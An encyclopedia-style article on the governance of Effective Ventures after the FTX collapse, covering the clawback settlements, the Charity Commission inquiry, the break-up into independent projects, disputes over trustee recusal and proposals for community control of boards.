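# The debate over Effective Ventures and the governance of effective altruism after FTX

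## Effective Ventures and its ties to FTX in November 2022

Effective Ventures (EV) is the shared name of two affiliated charities, one British and one American, that legally housed many of the main projects of effective altruism. Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement whose followers use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. Many of them give away a large part of their income or choose a career on that basis. When FTX, one of the movement's biggest donors, collapsed in November 2022, about a dozen projects with a combined budget of more than $100 million were part of EV and shared its boards and legal risks. Critics soon called for splitting up EV, changing who governed it, and publicly investigating how its leaders had dealt with FTX.

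The donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, an American entrepreneur and a committed effective altruist. He founded FTX, an exchange where customers traded and stored cryptocurrencies, and a trading firm, Alameda Research. FTX and affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, sued the next month over a fraud that it alleged had cost customers $8 billion, according to The Block's *Judge approves $12.7 billion settlement between FTX and CFTC*. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried.

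### From umbrella to fiscal sponsor

In 2011 effective altruists in Oxford had two main organisations. Giving What We Can asked people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours gave career advice. Both needed a legal entity, so their founders created one for the two of them and named it the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The company was formed in February 2012 and registered as a charity that November, according to *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report on EV UK by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. The charity's governing document lets the trustees pursue any purpose that English law counts as charitable, so it could later take in projects as varied as a magazine and an institute for AI policy.

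The umbrella then began to run conferences, support local groups, host an online forum and maintain a team for problems within the community. The group doing this work had its own staff and head, and people called it CEA too. "CEA" could therefore mean either the community team, which ran the conferences, or the charity around it, which included 80,000 Hours. In September 2022 the board renamed the umbrella Effective Ventures and left the old name to the community team. The change was announced in passing, in a post mainly about the operations staff, and months later many readers still confused the two.

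The confusion between EV and CEA affected who got blamed for the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that EV had bought as a venue for residential workshops. EV trustee Owen Cotton-Barratt drove the project, and EV's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, paid for it. A reader who still knew the umbrella organization as CEA would naturally have blamed the people who ran the conferences.

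Those operations staff also explain how EV became a fiscal sponsor, a charity that houses projects inside its own legal entity and handles their money, staff and compliance. They started as a team of two within CEA and soon also worked for 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and a couple of other in-house projects, then for smaller and newer groups. The team separated from CEA at the end of 2021 and expanded over the next nine months to support more organisations. By September 2022 it was close to capacity and still inviting new projects to apply.

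When FTX failed, EV housed eleven projects and three individuals doing independent research:

- 80,000 Hours, the careers service
- Asterisk, a magazine
- BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and other risks
- Centre for Effective Altruism, by now only the community team
- Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute
- EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants from them
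- Forethought Foundation, which supported academic research on global priorities
- Giving What We Can, the pledge organisation
- Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and makes grants
- Non-Trivial, a programme for teenagers
- Wytham Abbey, the workshop venue

### What a project gained and what it gave up

A project that joined EV could avoid the slow process of setting up its own charities in Britain and the United States. It could hire staff and take tax-deductible gifts in both countries, and the British charity also had the equivalent Dutch status. EV's staff ran the payroll, arranged visas, kept the accounts, managed offices and looked after data protection. This was very valuable to a venture of one or two people, who could start their actual work almost immediately and share the cost of specialists they could not have hired alone.

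A project inside EV had no separate legal existence, so it could not own anything, employ anyone or be sued in its own name. EV owned the assets and employed the staff, and its trustees were legally responsible for whatever the project did. This was easy to forget day to day, because project heads raised their own money and decided what their teams worked on. They were closer to chief executives than to heads of department, and they could usually leave if they wanted to. But none of them had a board of their own, so the same trustees had to set policies acceptable to both a research institute whose staff wanted quiet and a campaign whose staff wanted publicity.

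The projects also shared risk. If one project accepted money that turned out to be tainted, the claim fell on the charity, and so on every other project in it. EV had no policy for a project that endangered the others through a reckless decision, bad press or running out of funds. Running out of funds was already a problem in 2022, when some projects spent grants that the FTX Foundation, Bankman-Fried's philanthropic arm, had promised but not yet paid. These projects were in effect spending EV's general reserves, which nobody had allotted to them.

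### Two boards and no chief executive

EV UK and EV US are separate legal entities, as Effective Ventures' *EV's Structure and Charitable Status* explains, and each had its own volunteer board. It is less clear how separate they were in practice. As late as December 2022, EV's website described EV UK as the "sole member" of EV US, which would normally give it the power to choose EV US's directors. That month the charities began clarifying their independence, and they later put the terms into a written affiliation agreement.

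Neither charity had a chief executive, so the boards made the decisions that concerned EV as a whole. This meant that part-time volunteers were doing an executive's job as well as a trustee's. They worked more hours than most charity trustees do, but they oversaw a dozen projects, so each project got less of their time than it would have got from its own board.

The boards had few professional staff to support them. In mid-2022 EV had one in-house lawyer, who had started in July, four months before the bankruptcy, and covered every project that operated in Britain. EV US had no full-time in-house lawyer, and the British charity had no dedicated finance team until 2022. These arrangements dated from when the charity was far smaller. The boards had begun to discuss reform before FTX failed, but had carried out little of it. The Charity Commission later cleared the trustees of misconduct over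 the FTX money, but recorded the lack of a finance team as one of several weaknesses.

### The grants and the two trustees

FTX gave to charity through the FTX Foundation, which created a grantmaking body called the Future Fund. By 1 September 2022 the fund had awarded $160 million, Fortune (2022) reported. This included $13.9 million for CEA and $15 million for Longview, both EV projects, which together made up nearly a fifth of the total. Longview was to use its share to make its own grants in areas such as nuclear weapons policy and global priorities research. Fortune also reported that substantial sums had gone to groups with close ties to the fund's board members.

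EV UK depended on FTX for a good part of its expected income, and two trustees on its small board also had roles in FTX's philanthropy. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation. Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, had the lesser role of unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. After the collapse, both stayed out of the board's decisions about FTX.

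### The settlement

When a company fails, the people winding it up can try to recover its earlier payments, including gifts, to share the money among its creditors. Lawyers call this a clawback. A charity may have to return a donation it accepted in good faith, because a clawback doesn't require proof that the charity knew of any fraud.

EV settled. On 14 November 2023 Cameron (2023), in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*, reported that FTX had asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve a deal with EV US. The British charity reached its own agreement. Between them they repaid everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022:

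| Charity | Repaid to the FTX estate |
|---|---|
| EV UK | $4,246,503 |
| EV US | $22,540,000 |
| Both together | $26,786,503 |

The American figure is the joint total minus the British share that the Charity Commission published, and it matches the sum in the court papers. At the time of the bankruptcy, EV UK still held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money, which it ringfenced. At the exchange rates of the day, this was roughly the amount it later returned.

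The FTX estate recovered all the money EV US had received in 2022, but in effect gave up on about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. Commenters found these earlier gifts in court filings, which they discussed in a thread started by the forum user Habryka. One commenter thought the 2018 payments would have been hard to recover anyway, because they were made more than four years before FTX went bankrupt and it is much less certain that Alameda was already insolvent then. His best guess was that EV US had no workable defence for the 2022 transfers, though he allowed that it might have had one and decided that a court fight over stolen money would look too bad.

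The filings also give a rough idea of which projects the American money was meant for. About $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship scheme for high-school students, and some $750,000 each was for Giving What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds. Most of the rest, up to about $18.5 million, was for CEA and Longview. The Future Fund had announced $28.9 million for those two. Even if all of the British share was also for them, around $6 million of the announced sum never reached EV in 2022. Perhaps the fund paid some of it by another route or in another year. But the shortfall fits what is known of EV's budgets, in which EV had already begun to count promised FTX money as income.

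EV made the repayment with money that had come from FTX, and covered the rest with funds whose original donor had agreed to that purpose. No project had to use its other donations. EV did not name the donor, but Habryka guessed it was Open Philanthropy.

Sources give two very different totals for the settlement, usually because the two charities have nearly the same name. The British charity is legally "Effective Ventures Foundation", and its American sister is "Effective Ventures Foundation USA, Inc." BeInCrypto's *FTX Fallout Continues* says "the Effective Ventures Foundation" is repaying about $26.8 million and also mentions the British regulator's investigation, which makes the joint total look like the British charity's share, when that share was less than a sixth of it. When the Charity Commission published its $4.2 million figure in May 2024, Habryka at first thought it contradicted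 EV's announcement, until a reply confirmed that the regulator had looked only at EV UK.

### From the bankruptcy to the decision to close

- **11 November 2022:** FTX and its affiliates file for bankruptcy.
- **19 November 2022:** EV UK reports the matter to the Charity Commission as a serious incident. In the same month Howie Lempel becomes its interim chief executive, the first person to hold such a post there.
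- **2 December 2022:** EV UK's trustees tell the Commission that they have excluded the conflicted trustees from decisions about the bankruptcy.
- **19 December 2022:** The Commission opens a statutory inquiry into EV UK, a formal investigation with legal powers to demand information.
- **January 2023:** Zachary Robinson becomes interim chief executive of EV US.
- **September 2023:** The law firm Mintz finishes an investigation, which EV had commissioned, into EV's relationship with FTX.
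- **November 2023:** FTX asks the bankruptcy court to approve the settlement with EV US.
- **December 2023:** EV announces that both charities have settled, and that all its projects will move into legal entities of their own over the next one to two years. It will take on no new ones.

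## The proposal to split Effective Ventures into independent organisations

In December 2022, a month after FTX failed, Ludwig's *Bad Omens in current EA Governance* (2022) called for EV to be broken up. It appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, which CEA runs, and began as a planned comment on another user's explanation of how EV differed from CEA. Ludwig found it "very strange" that 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and EA Funds all answered to one board.

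Other readers were learning this at about the same time because of Wytham Abbey. EV had bought the house on 1 April 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025*, and by December forum users were arguing about it. Critics thought a manor house was a luxury its buyers had talked themselves into, and wanted EV to publish its reasoning for such purchases. They had to find out what EV was before they could work out who had approved this one. One commenter under Ludwig's post considered the new interest in EV's structure one of the better results of the argument.

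### The complaint and its corrections

Ludwig's most concrete complaint was that parts of EV recommended and funded one another. Giving What We Can recommended funds to donors, including some of EV's own, such as Longview's Longtermism Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, had made grants to other EV projects, which legally meant that EV was paying itself. These grants included $177,000 in July 2021 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). EV's introductory website, effectivealtruism.org, linked to 80,000 Hours but not to Probably Good, a competing careers service.

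Ludwig also warned that trouble in one project could spread to the rest, and that the structure gave EV's board control over the movement's strategy. He at first thought this control was the structure's purpose. He proposed breaking EV into independent projects, especially those that hand out or receive money, and thinking of EV as a single organisation until that happened. He also wanted Giving What We Can's members to demand control over it.

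After a researcher at Giving What We Can replied, Ludwig corrected three claims. Giving What We Can did disclose its conflicts of interest, on a page Ludwig had missed. The Longtermism Fund had already promised to report its spending, and its first report was due the day the researcher replied. Ludwig also withdrew the accusation about motive, and now believed that EV's founders had wanted to share operations and oversight. Ludwig left the complaints about EV's payments to itself and about the website's links in the post.

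The reply also stressed that Giving What We Can ran its own affairs, including hiring. It relied on five outside evaluators for its recommendations, two of which were EV projects, and it acknowledged that this was in tension with avoiding conflicts of interest. Ludwig said the reply led to trusting Giving What We Can and EV "a fair bit more", but doubted that anything protected this independence for the future. After the corrections, that doubt was the strongest part of the case for a split, because the projects were independent only as long as the trustees left them alone, which the trustees had no legal obligation to do.

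### What leaving would cost

EV's defenders mostly accepted that conflicts of interest were a real danger, but thought a break-up was a poor remedy. One commenter with close personal ties to several EV projects wrote that the projects' staff already saw themselves as working for separate organisations, which had joined EV mainly for its operations team. The commenter argued that after a break-up each project would have to duplicate that team's work, and that Ludwig had not taken this into account. An EV employee argued elsewhere that the movement's organisations were, if anything, too small, because even the largest were tiny next to companies and missed out on economies of scale.

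Several people asked whether a project could buy the same services and stay legally separate. Peter Wildeford, who ran a similar sponsorship scheme at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, answered in the replies to *Bad Omens in current EA Governance* that a project could not get the full service that way. A project can hire outside lawyers and accountants, but in the United States it can't use a charity's tax-exempt status unless it is legally part of the charity. He thought his scheme had saved the staff of Epoch, a young research group it had sponsored, hundreds of hours of work and at least a year of waiting to hire an operations chief and file paperwork.

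For an established organisation, much of the difficulty of becoming independent lay in the move itself. Giving What We Can would have to set up new charities in Britain and the United States, then cancel and restart every recurring donation. It would inevitably lose some donors, and it worried most about people who had left it money in their wills. It would also have to transfer its contacts without breaching their privacy. It estimated that many versions of the move would set it back by one to two years through lost growth and distraction from its main work. It was still considering steps towards independence.

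Other commenters thought these obstacles were exaggerated. One, who had founded a British charity, guessed that with a knowledgeable lawyer from the start, registration would have taken less than ten hours of work and a few months of waiting. Another, writing about American practice, pointed out that charities routinely outsource bookkeeping and payroll, and that some firms even take on legal responsibility for a client's HR. This commenter put the total saving in fixed costs from sharing a legal entity in the low tens of thousands of dollars, including about $10,000 a year for a law firm to register a charity for fundraising in every state. That hardly matters to an organisation with a budget of several million, so fiscal sponsors outside effective altruism mostly house small or temporary projects.

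Wildeford was largely talking about groups that were just starting, while his critics were talking about organisations that spent millions, and EV housed both. The critics also had an answer to Giving What We Can's estimate. A project's affairs probably become harder to untangle the longer it stays in EV, so a large project that delays leaving because of the cost will face a higher cost later.

One commenter suggested a compromise in which each project would become a legal entity with its own board and money, and would pay EV to do the work. The project would own its name and assets, and either side could end the contract. Under the existing arrangement, only EV could end the relationship.

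### How one project's shortfall reached the others

The FTX collapse had already shown that Ludwig was right to worry about shared risk. The clearest example of how that risk worked is the grants that FTX promised in 2022 and never paid.

Suppose a project has £500,000 in hand and a promise of another £500,000 from FTX. It hires staff and commits to spending £800,000. FTX then goes bankrupt, leaving the project £300,000 short. EV signed the employment contracts, so it has to pay. It can't use money that donors gave specifically for another project, so it draws on its general funds, which the trustees can spend as they like but had not committed to this project. EV also needs those funds to pay for lawyers and shared staff during the crisis, because the FTX estate can demand back the grants that FTX had already paid.

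The sums are invented, but some EV projects did draw on general funds in this way in 2022. People called this correlated risk, meaning that one event could damage many projects at once, including some that had never dealt with FTX.

EV UK's general funds were also small compared with its total funds. Effective Ventures reported that the charity had £46.9 million in July 2023. Of this, £28.0 million was restricted to particular purposes and £13.5 million belonged to the Wytham Abbey fund, which left £5.4 million in general funds.

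Besides the financial risk, sharing legal entities limited what projects could say. After the collapse, EV's lawyers advised its people to say little about FTX, and the resulting policy covered projects that badly wanted to speak as well as those that had no reason to. Separate legal entities would solve that problem and stop one project's debts from falling on another. They would do much less to reduce dependence on a single donor, because a project that relies on Open Philanthropy will continue to rely on it after leaving EV. In the year to June 2025, Open Philanthropy still provided £7.1 million of EV UK's £11.2 million in grants and donations.

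### The repairs EV tried first

EV spent about a year trying to fix the structure before deciding to close. Each charity appointed a chief executive, which by Zachary Robinson's count cut the number of main decision-makers from seven to two. In early 2023 EV UK also adopted a written scheme setting out which powers the board delegated to its executives and project heads.

Robinson became head of CEA in February 2024. EV US looked for a new chief executive to replace him but found no suitable candidate, so he continued to run EV US on reduced hours while leading CEA, which was preparing to leave it. He promised to declare any conflicts of interest to the board and to stay out of decisions where appropriate, such as those about CEA's departure.

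EV introduced new financial controls to address the problem of promised money. It required projects to hold enough money to survive a crisis, set conditions on their spending, and took steps to prevent them from running out of funds in a disorderly way. It hired more experienced finance staff, and EV US changed auditors. In 2024 EV was still making improvements its auditors had requested, including more thorough reconciliation of its accounts.

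EV also began checking the background of anyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000 to it or its projects. This threshold was low, at less than 0.1% of what the two charities received in 2023. EV kept a list of people whose money it would refuse. At least one project decided not to approach a donor because of the new process.

Robinson nevertheless thought it unlikely that these checks would have uncovered the fraud at FTX. EV's screening software relies mainly on existing legal investigations and reports of misconduct, so it can easily miss a fraudster nobody has caught. He thought that detecting Bankman-Fried's fraud would have taken at least a financial audit by experts, which a charity can hardly demand of a donor. The checks may still keep out people with a known record of misconduct.

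### Why the boards closed EV

EV UK's trustees decided in November 2023 to move every project into a new entity. Most of the projects had said they wanted to leave. Effective Ventures announced the plan for both charities the next month, once it considered matters with the FTX estate resolved. 80,000 Hours' *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation* says it had investigated the idea in May 2023 and had considered it at various points over the previous three years. So at least one large project had thought about independence well before FTX's collapse or Ludwig's post.

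One of the boards' main reasons for the split was correlated risk. A charity with a lot of money is an attractive target for a lawsuit, and every extra project adds people who might have grounds to sue. Another reason was that the projects disagreed about publicity, and EV had never told them how much risk it was prepared to take. Reforms after FTX were often compromises that annoyed different projects in different ways. The boards also expected trustees with only one project to look after to supervise it more closely.

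Robinson hoped that somebody would responsibly set up a new fiscal sponsor, but he thought starting afresh was better than reforming a charity with EV's reputation and two parallel sets of boards and chief executives. He and the trustees expected the projects to do about as much good outside EV, although he accepted that running their own operations would burden the smaller ones.

The boards shared Ludwig's worry about legal risk, and they wanted to decentralise the movement so that it would be more resilient and projects could pursue their own goals. They did not cite Ludwig's complaint about payments between EV's own funds and projects, which was still unresolved when EA Funds had to decide where to go.

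### The departures

Five projects left within the one to two years that EV had allowed:

| Project | Left EV |
|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | 31 August 2024 |
| GovAI | 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought | 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial | 11 April 2025 |

By February 2026, Longview, BlueDot Impact and Asterisk had also left, and only CEA remained. EV UK's income fell from £31.7 million in the year to June 2024 to £12.1 million the year after, and its average number of staff fell from 109 to 68. In the second year, EV UK granted £4.9 million to Giving What We Can's new British charity and about £306,000 to Non-Trivial.

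Giving What We Can left roughly nine months after the announcement. It reported some early benefits, including more control over its costs and faster processing of gifts made by bank transfer, shares or cryptocurrency. It gave no figures for the recurring donations or bequests it lost in the move, so its forecast of losing one to two years' growth is hard to check. 80,000 Hours set up two British entities, each with its own board. One runs the services, and the other is a charity that handles donations and owns the intellectual property. 80,000 Hours welcomed more control over its systems and staff benefits but did not expect independence to change its programmes.

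EV closed its Wytham Abbey venue in the year to June 2024 and put the house on the market that summer at the price it had originally paid. Property valuers then advised a much lower price because the market had weakened. EV UK wrote £8.6 million off the value of the house and sold it for £6 million in November 2025, about 41% of its book value before the write-down. In the year to June 2025, EV also moved about £280,000 from its central funds to cover the empty house's running costs.

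### EA Funds joins CEA

Early in 2025, EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) decided to leave EV as a single organisation under CEA's name, rather than separately, and they announced the decision in April. CEA's *EA Funds and CEA are merging* gave practical reasons. EA Funds had an eight-figure turnover and made grants in several countries under complicated regulations, but it had only two full-time employees and had depended on EV's operations staff more than most projects did. CEA was building its own operations team, and leaving together required only one set of new legal entities. EA Funds' finances also suggest a practical motive, since its operating fund was £141,442 in deficit in June 2025 and CEA was to cover the gap.

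The merger went against Ludwig's advice to separate the bodies that give out money from those that receive it. CEA runs programmes for the effective altruism community, and one of the EA Funds pays for community projects, including some that compete with CEA's. CEA acknowledged that these competitors might now find it harder to get funding, and that grantmakers might favour CEA in ways it could not fully correct. It judged the gain in stability to be worth this risk.

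Under limits set by CEA, each fund's donations can only go to that fund's grants, and EA Funds will not pay CEA's operating costs. These rules block the most obvious way for CEA to pay itself, but they do less to protect applicants who compete with CEA, because a grantmaker can turn down a good proposal without breaking either rule. CEA founded EA Funds in 2017, and the two were together until 2020, when they separated so that each could concentrate on its own work.

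The plan was to merge and leave EV on the same day, 1 July 2025. The exit was delayed, so the merger went ahead inside EV.

### The last project

CEA had announced its own departure in January 2024. In *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*, it explained that it expected to work better with in-house operations and its own legal entities. In February 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) reported that the process had taken longer than planned and that it now aimed to leave in early to mid-2026.

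A reader asked why CEA should still leave EV when no other projects remained in it. CEA replied that it wanted a legal structure designed for one independent organisation. EV's structure needs a chief executive in each country, for example, while the new structure needs only one. This argument is much narrower than the one for closing EV in 2023, because other projects' mistakes within EV could no longer hurt CEA.

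The move was also expensive. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) records a grant of $460,000 to EV UK towards it, and Open Philanthropy gave EV US another $990,000 at the same time. Together these grants are many times the savings that the sceptical commenter had attributed to sharing a legal entity, though that estimate left out the cost of moving. The defenders' warning about duplicated work also had some merit, since CEA's operations team grew from 5 people to 16 during 2025. But CEA hired nine people from EV's operations staff that year, and its spending, excluding EA Funds and an Oxford office that it had taken over, rose by only 0.4%.

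It is unclear whether CEA has left EV. EV UK was still a registered charity in May 2026, according to Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation*, but its trustees had never expected to wind it down before 2026. By late November 2026, CEA's *Meet the team* listed EV's former head of finance and EV US's former general counsel as staff. It also described one employee's work on the spin-out in the past tense, which would fit equally well with a completed move or with a contractor whose part in it had ended. Robinson had planned a five-member board for the independent CEA, but its membership is also unclear.

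## Who sat on the boards and whom they answered to

Splitting EV up would give each project its own trustees, but it didn't settle who they should be or who could remove them. Critics of EV's boards complained that some trustees had loyalties elsewhere, most obviously to FTX's foundation, and that effective altruists outside the boards had no say over who sat on them. Critics often conflated the two complaints. EV did a lot to address conflicting loyalties but almost nothing to give outsiders control over the boards.

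### Recusal or removal

In November 2022 the forum user Fods12 argued, in *The FTX crisis highlights a deeper cultural problem within EA*, that FTX's collapse fitted an old pattern. In 2009 somebody had stolen more than $100,000 from the Singularity Institute, an early AI research group. CEA had high executive turnover and too little board supervision between 2016 and 2019, and 80,000 Hours had kept poor financial records in 2018. Fods12 blamed a culture in which young, idealistic friends trusted one another and found procedures dull, but conceded that the older organisations had improved. The examples are decent evidence that the problem was old, but they don't show that it was unusual, because Fods12 acknowledged having no data on whether other movements did any better.

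EV first responded to the FTX conflict of interest with recusal, which means staying out of a discussion and vote. Beckstead sat on both boards and MacAskill on the British one. Howie Lempel, EV UK's interim chief executive, confirmed that both men had been recused from FTX decisions since the first week of the crisis, and that staff had learned of this in mid-November. EV UK had only five trustees, so three were left to make those decisions. One commenter thought that recusing nearly half the board was far from ideal, but better than letting the two take part.

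Some people wanted both men off the boards. In early 2023 a commenter from Rethink Priorities argued that a conventional board would have removed them in November. The commenter did not believe that either had condoned fraud, but thought that EV's trustees needed the community's trust and that fairness did not entitle anyone to a seat. Others thought removal would be unjust because nobody had shown what the two had personally got wrong. They said recusal exists for cases where a board has no good reason to remove someone. Another suggestion was a formal leave of absence, which implies no guilt and would also have covered decisions unrelated to FTX. An EV US trustee replied that the US board was waiting for the law firm Mintz's report before deciding whether to remove anyone over FTX.

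Only the boards could settle this argument. Some British charities have members who elect the trustees, but EV UK's existing trustees vote in new ones, according to Effective Ventures' accounts. People on the forum could object to a trustee, but they had no power over the appointment.

### What the Charity Commission found

The Charity Commission published the result of its inquiry into EV UK on 22 May 2024, about 17 months after opening it. The inquiry examined whether the trustees were protecting the charity's money and how they handled their ties to funders. The Commission used its legal powers several times to get documents from the trustees and third parties.

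The Charity Commission concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after FTX collapsed. They ringfenced the FTX funds and obtained a defence against money laundering from the National Crime Agency. This defence protects an organisation that has to handle money it suspects is criminal. The Commission also found no evidence of an unmanaged conflict of interest over the FTX Foundation's grants, or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests.

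According to the same report, EV UK's governing document contained rules on conflicts of interest, but the charity had not trained trustees or staff to recognise conflicts or told them how to report them. Until October 2022, the month before FTX failed, new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts when they joined. EV UK also had financial policies that it did not follow or regularly review as its income grew. In a press release, the Charity Commission (2024) added that it was "not always clear in what capacity" Beckstead and MacAskill were acting.

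The favourable finding on conflicts is a little weaker than it sounds. A charity that doesn't ask trustees about their outside interests will have few records of conflicts that went wrong, so an investigator might find no evidence either way. Beckstead's colleagues didn't need a disclosure form to learn that he ran FTX's foundation, so the larger problem was probably that they were reluctant to bring it up. Robinson later wrote that the boards' culture gave trustees little reason to suggest that a colleague step out of a decision.

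The inquiry also left out EV US, which had received most of the FTX money and had Beckstead on its board too.

### New trustees and new rules

By October 2024 everyone who had been a trustee of either charity when FTX collapsed had left. Some left because they were recused from FTX matters, which made up so much of the boards' work that they could contribute little. Others were burnt out or wanted to spend their time on other things. Other departures followed a misconduct claim, or disagreements with EV's board and the movement's leaders. MacAskill announced in June 2023 that he would step down once the British board had more capacity, so the shortage of trustees seems to have kept him there longer.

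EV advertised openly for trustees in 2023, as did Rethink Priorities and One for the World, a charity that encourages people to pledge donations. Boards in the movement had often recruited through personal networks. One for the World found more than 20 people who met its standard, including some it would never have dared to approach. This suggests that good trustees were less scarce than many people assumed, although the job at EV was much harder. Its boards met for an hour twice a week for many months, even after the charities had hired chief executives. Candidates could not see legally privileged documents before joining, and English law makes it very difficult to pay a charity's trustees.

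EV's vetting also became much more thorough. Current trustees interviewed each candidate, who declared conflicts of interest in response to prompts and listed any past controversies that might surface. EV consulted CEA's community health team, which deals with interpersonal problems in the movement, and checked the candidate's social media. It got a character reference from someone the candidate named, then contacted other former colleagues itself. The heads of EV's projects were told who the finalists were and could object. The boards now gave more weight to operational experience and less to philosophy and familiarity with effective altruism, and they made integrity an explicit criterion.

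The new rules on conflicts of interest corrected most of what the Commission had criticised. New trustees receive training and sign a declaration of interests such as investments, gifts and close relationships, which EV UK's lawyers keep in a register. Every board meeting opens with a request for disclosures, and trustees must also disclose any relevant conflict when they pass a written resolution. Robinson reported that trustees had become more willing to prompt one another to recuse themselves, and he was slightly worried that this now happened too often, which could deprive the boards of useful votes.

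Robinson also said that the Commission's recommendations had not prompted any of EV's reforms. The dates mostly support him, since the Commission did not give its formal advice until January 2024, when much of the work was already done. But the inquiry very likely sped up the reforms, because it had been open for a year by then and Robinson noted that the Commission looks more favourably on charities that act before they are told to.

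The shortage of trustees got worse. In October 2024 EV UK had three trustees and EV US had four, which Robinson considered too few for charities that meant to continue. Even with no one recused, the new EV UK board was only as large as the old one had been with two trustees recused.

### The demand for community control

Better-vetted trustees still answered only to one another. *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words by about ten anonymous effective altruists, attacked this arrangement. They published it in January 2023 but had written most of it before FTX failed. They said the movement had no official leader, but a few people controlled the money, admission to the main conference and most dealings with the press. Those people also sat on many of the boards, MacAskill most of all.

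Their main example was MacAskill's attempt to broker a deal between Bankman-Fried and Elon Musk over the purchase of Twitter. Bankman-Fried had committed his fortune to effective altruism, so they thought the deal could have taken a large amount of money away from other projects, and that two men appeared to have made that decision alone.

The group's argument for democracy was largely practical. They cited research on collective intelligence, which they took to show that diverse groups whose members feel free to speak up make better decisions than a small, like-minded elite. They also pointed out that when leaders decide in private, everyone else can find the mistakes only afterwards. They borrowed many of their proposals from Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had earlier put a list of reforms to MacAskill and other leaders. Some came with deadlines:

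- **Six months:** organisations publish all their funding sources and explain how they make decisions.
- **Three years:** organisations settle strategy, funding and hiring policy democratically, and large funders such as Open Philanthropy split into smaller ones.
- **Five years:** each organisation halves its reliance on effective altruist funders and tech billionaires, and the movement makes its grant decisions collectively.

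They also wanted members to be able to elect leaders and recall them. At EV, that would have let members vote trustees out. An organisation's staff would still decide how to run it, while polls or randomly selected assemblies would handle questions for the whole movement. Collective grantmaking would start with small sums in a cause where mistakes would do little harm.

*Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform*, from the same month, took no position on elected leaders. Its author, a newcomer who had never taken money from the movement, thought the discussion was too vague, which let supporters of a reform ignore its costs and opponents attack a version nobody had proposed. The author suggested paying people to write up a dozen ideas in detail. At 17 hours each and $60 an hour, this would cost $12,240, or $15,300 with a margin for surprises.

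Ordinary donors would ideally pay for much of this and choose the topics, because large funders have an obvious interest in which proposals to limit their power get written. The author tentatively suggested setting each donor's votes at the square root of their donation. A $1,600 donor would then have 40 votes and a $49 donor would have 7, so about 33 times the money would buy less than six times the influence. The author offered about $350 if enough others joined in. Sceptics of reform had a reason to contribute too, since a bad idea usually looks worse once someone has worked out the details. One reader replied that the plan sounded like setting up a committee.

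### Who would get a vote

*The EA community does not own its donors' money*, also from January 2023, was the most direct reply to those who wanted funding decisions made democratically. Most of the money belonged to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Open Philanthropy, and a vote by other people could not oblige them to hand it over. Organisations could threaten to refuse their grants, but this would risk many people's livelihoods and be unlikely to attract new donors. The piece also argued that Open Philanthropy's leaders made better funding decisions than a randomly chosen panel would. It was unclear, too, who would be allowed to vote, since eligibility might depend on having read certain books, attended conferences, worked at the right organisations or donated a certain amount.

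Moskovitz wrote the first comment. He had seriously considered Cremer's proposal, partly because he disliked having the responsibility himself, but he could not work out who should get to vote. He had consulted Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, who had since started a group that came to favour choosing decision-makers by lottery. Rosenstein thought an electorate could work well only if it was defined by geography or included the entire world, because otherwise people could join just to vote themselves the money. Moskovitz doubted that a membership fee would stop them, and mentioned a nearly successful takeover of the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation.

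Alexander Berger, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, also objected that the usual moral arguments for democracy support giving power to everyone a decision affects, while effective altruists are a small, self-selected group. Another commenter felt no more entitled to decide how bed nets are distributed than the Kenyans who would sleep under them.

Supporters of democracy mostly responded by proposing versions with lower stakes. For instance, a board could keep a veto, or the community could vote only on grants that Open Philanthropy considered borderline, using several definitions of membership in parallel. If the vote controlled little enough money, a hostile takeover would hardly be worth the effort. These experiments seem worth trying, but they would leave nearly all the power with the people who already had it.

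I think the objection about ownership is much stronger against voting on Moskovitz's fortune than against electing EV's trustees.

A gift to a charity no longer belongs to the donor, and an elected trustee, like any other trustee, would have had to respect donors' restrictions. The people who had taken Giving What We Can's pledge could have been its electorate, though new pledgers could have voted long before giving much. *The EA community does not own its donors' money* conceded that more transparency and community input would be perfectly reasonable for EA Funds.

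EV adopted neither elections nor recall. The three-year deadline in *Doing EA Better* passed in January 2026, and that month EV UK's trustees approved accounts in which they confirmed that they still chose their own successors. EA Funds became part of CEA, and the series of paid proposals does not appear to have gone ahead. EV came closest to allowing outside influence when it advertised openly for trustees and let project heads object to finalists, but neither step gave ordinary members a vote.

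### The ties that remain

EV UK depended more on its main funder as it shrank. It reported £14.4 million from Open Philanthropy in the year to June 2024, or 45% of its income, and £7.1 million the next year, or 59%. The share rose largely because Giving What We Can took its donation platform with it when it left. The platform's fund brought in £8.4 million from donors in the earlier year and only £0.8 million in the later one. EV UK lists the loss of a major donor among its main risks, and its plan relies on Open Philanthropy giving ample warning before it cuts a project's funding.

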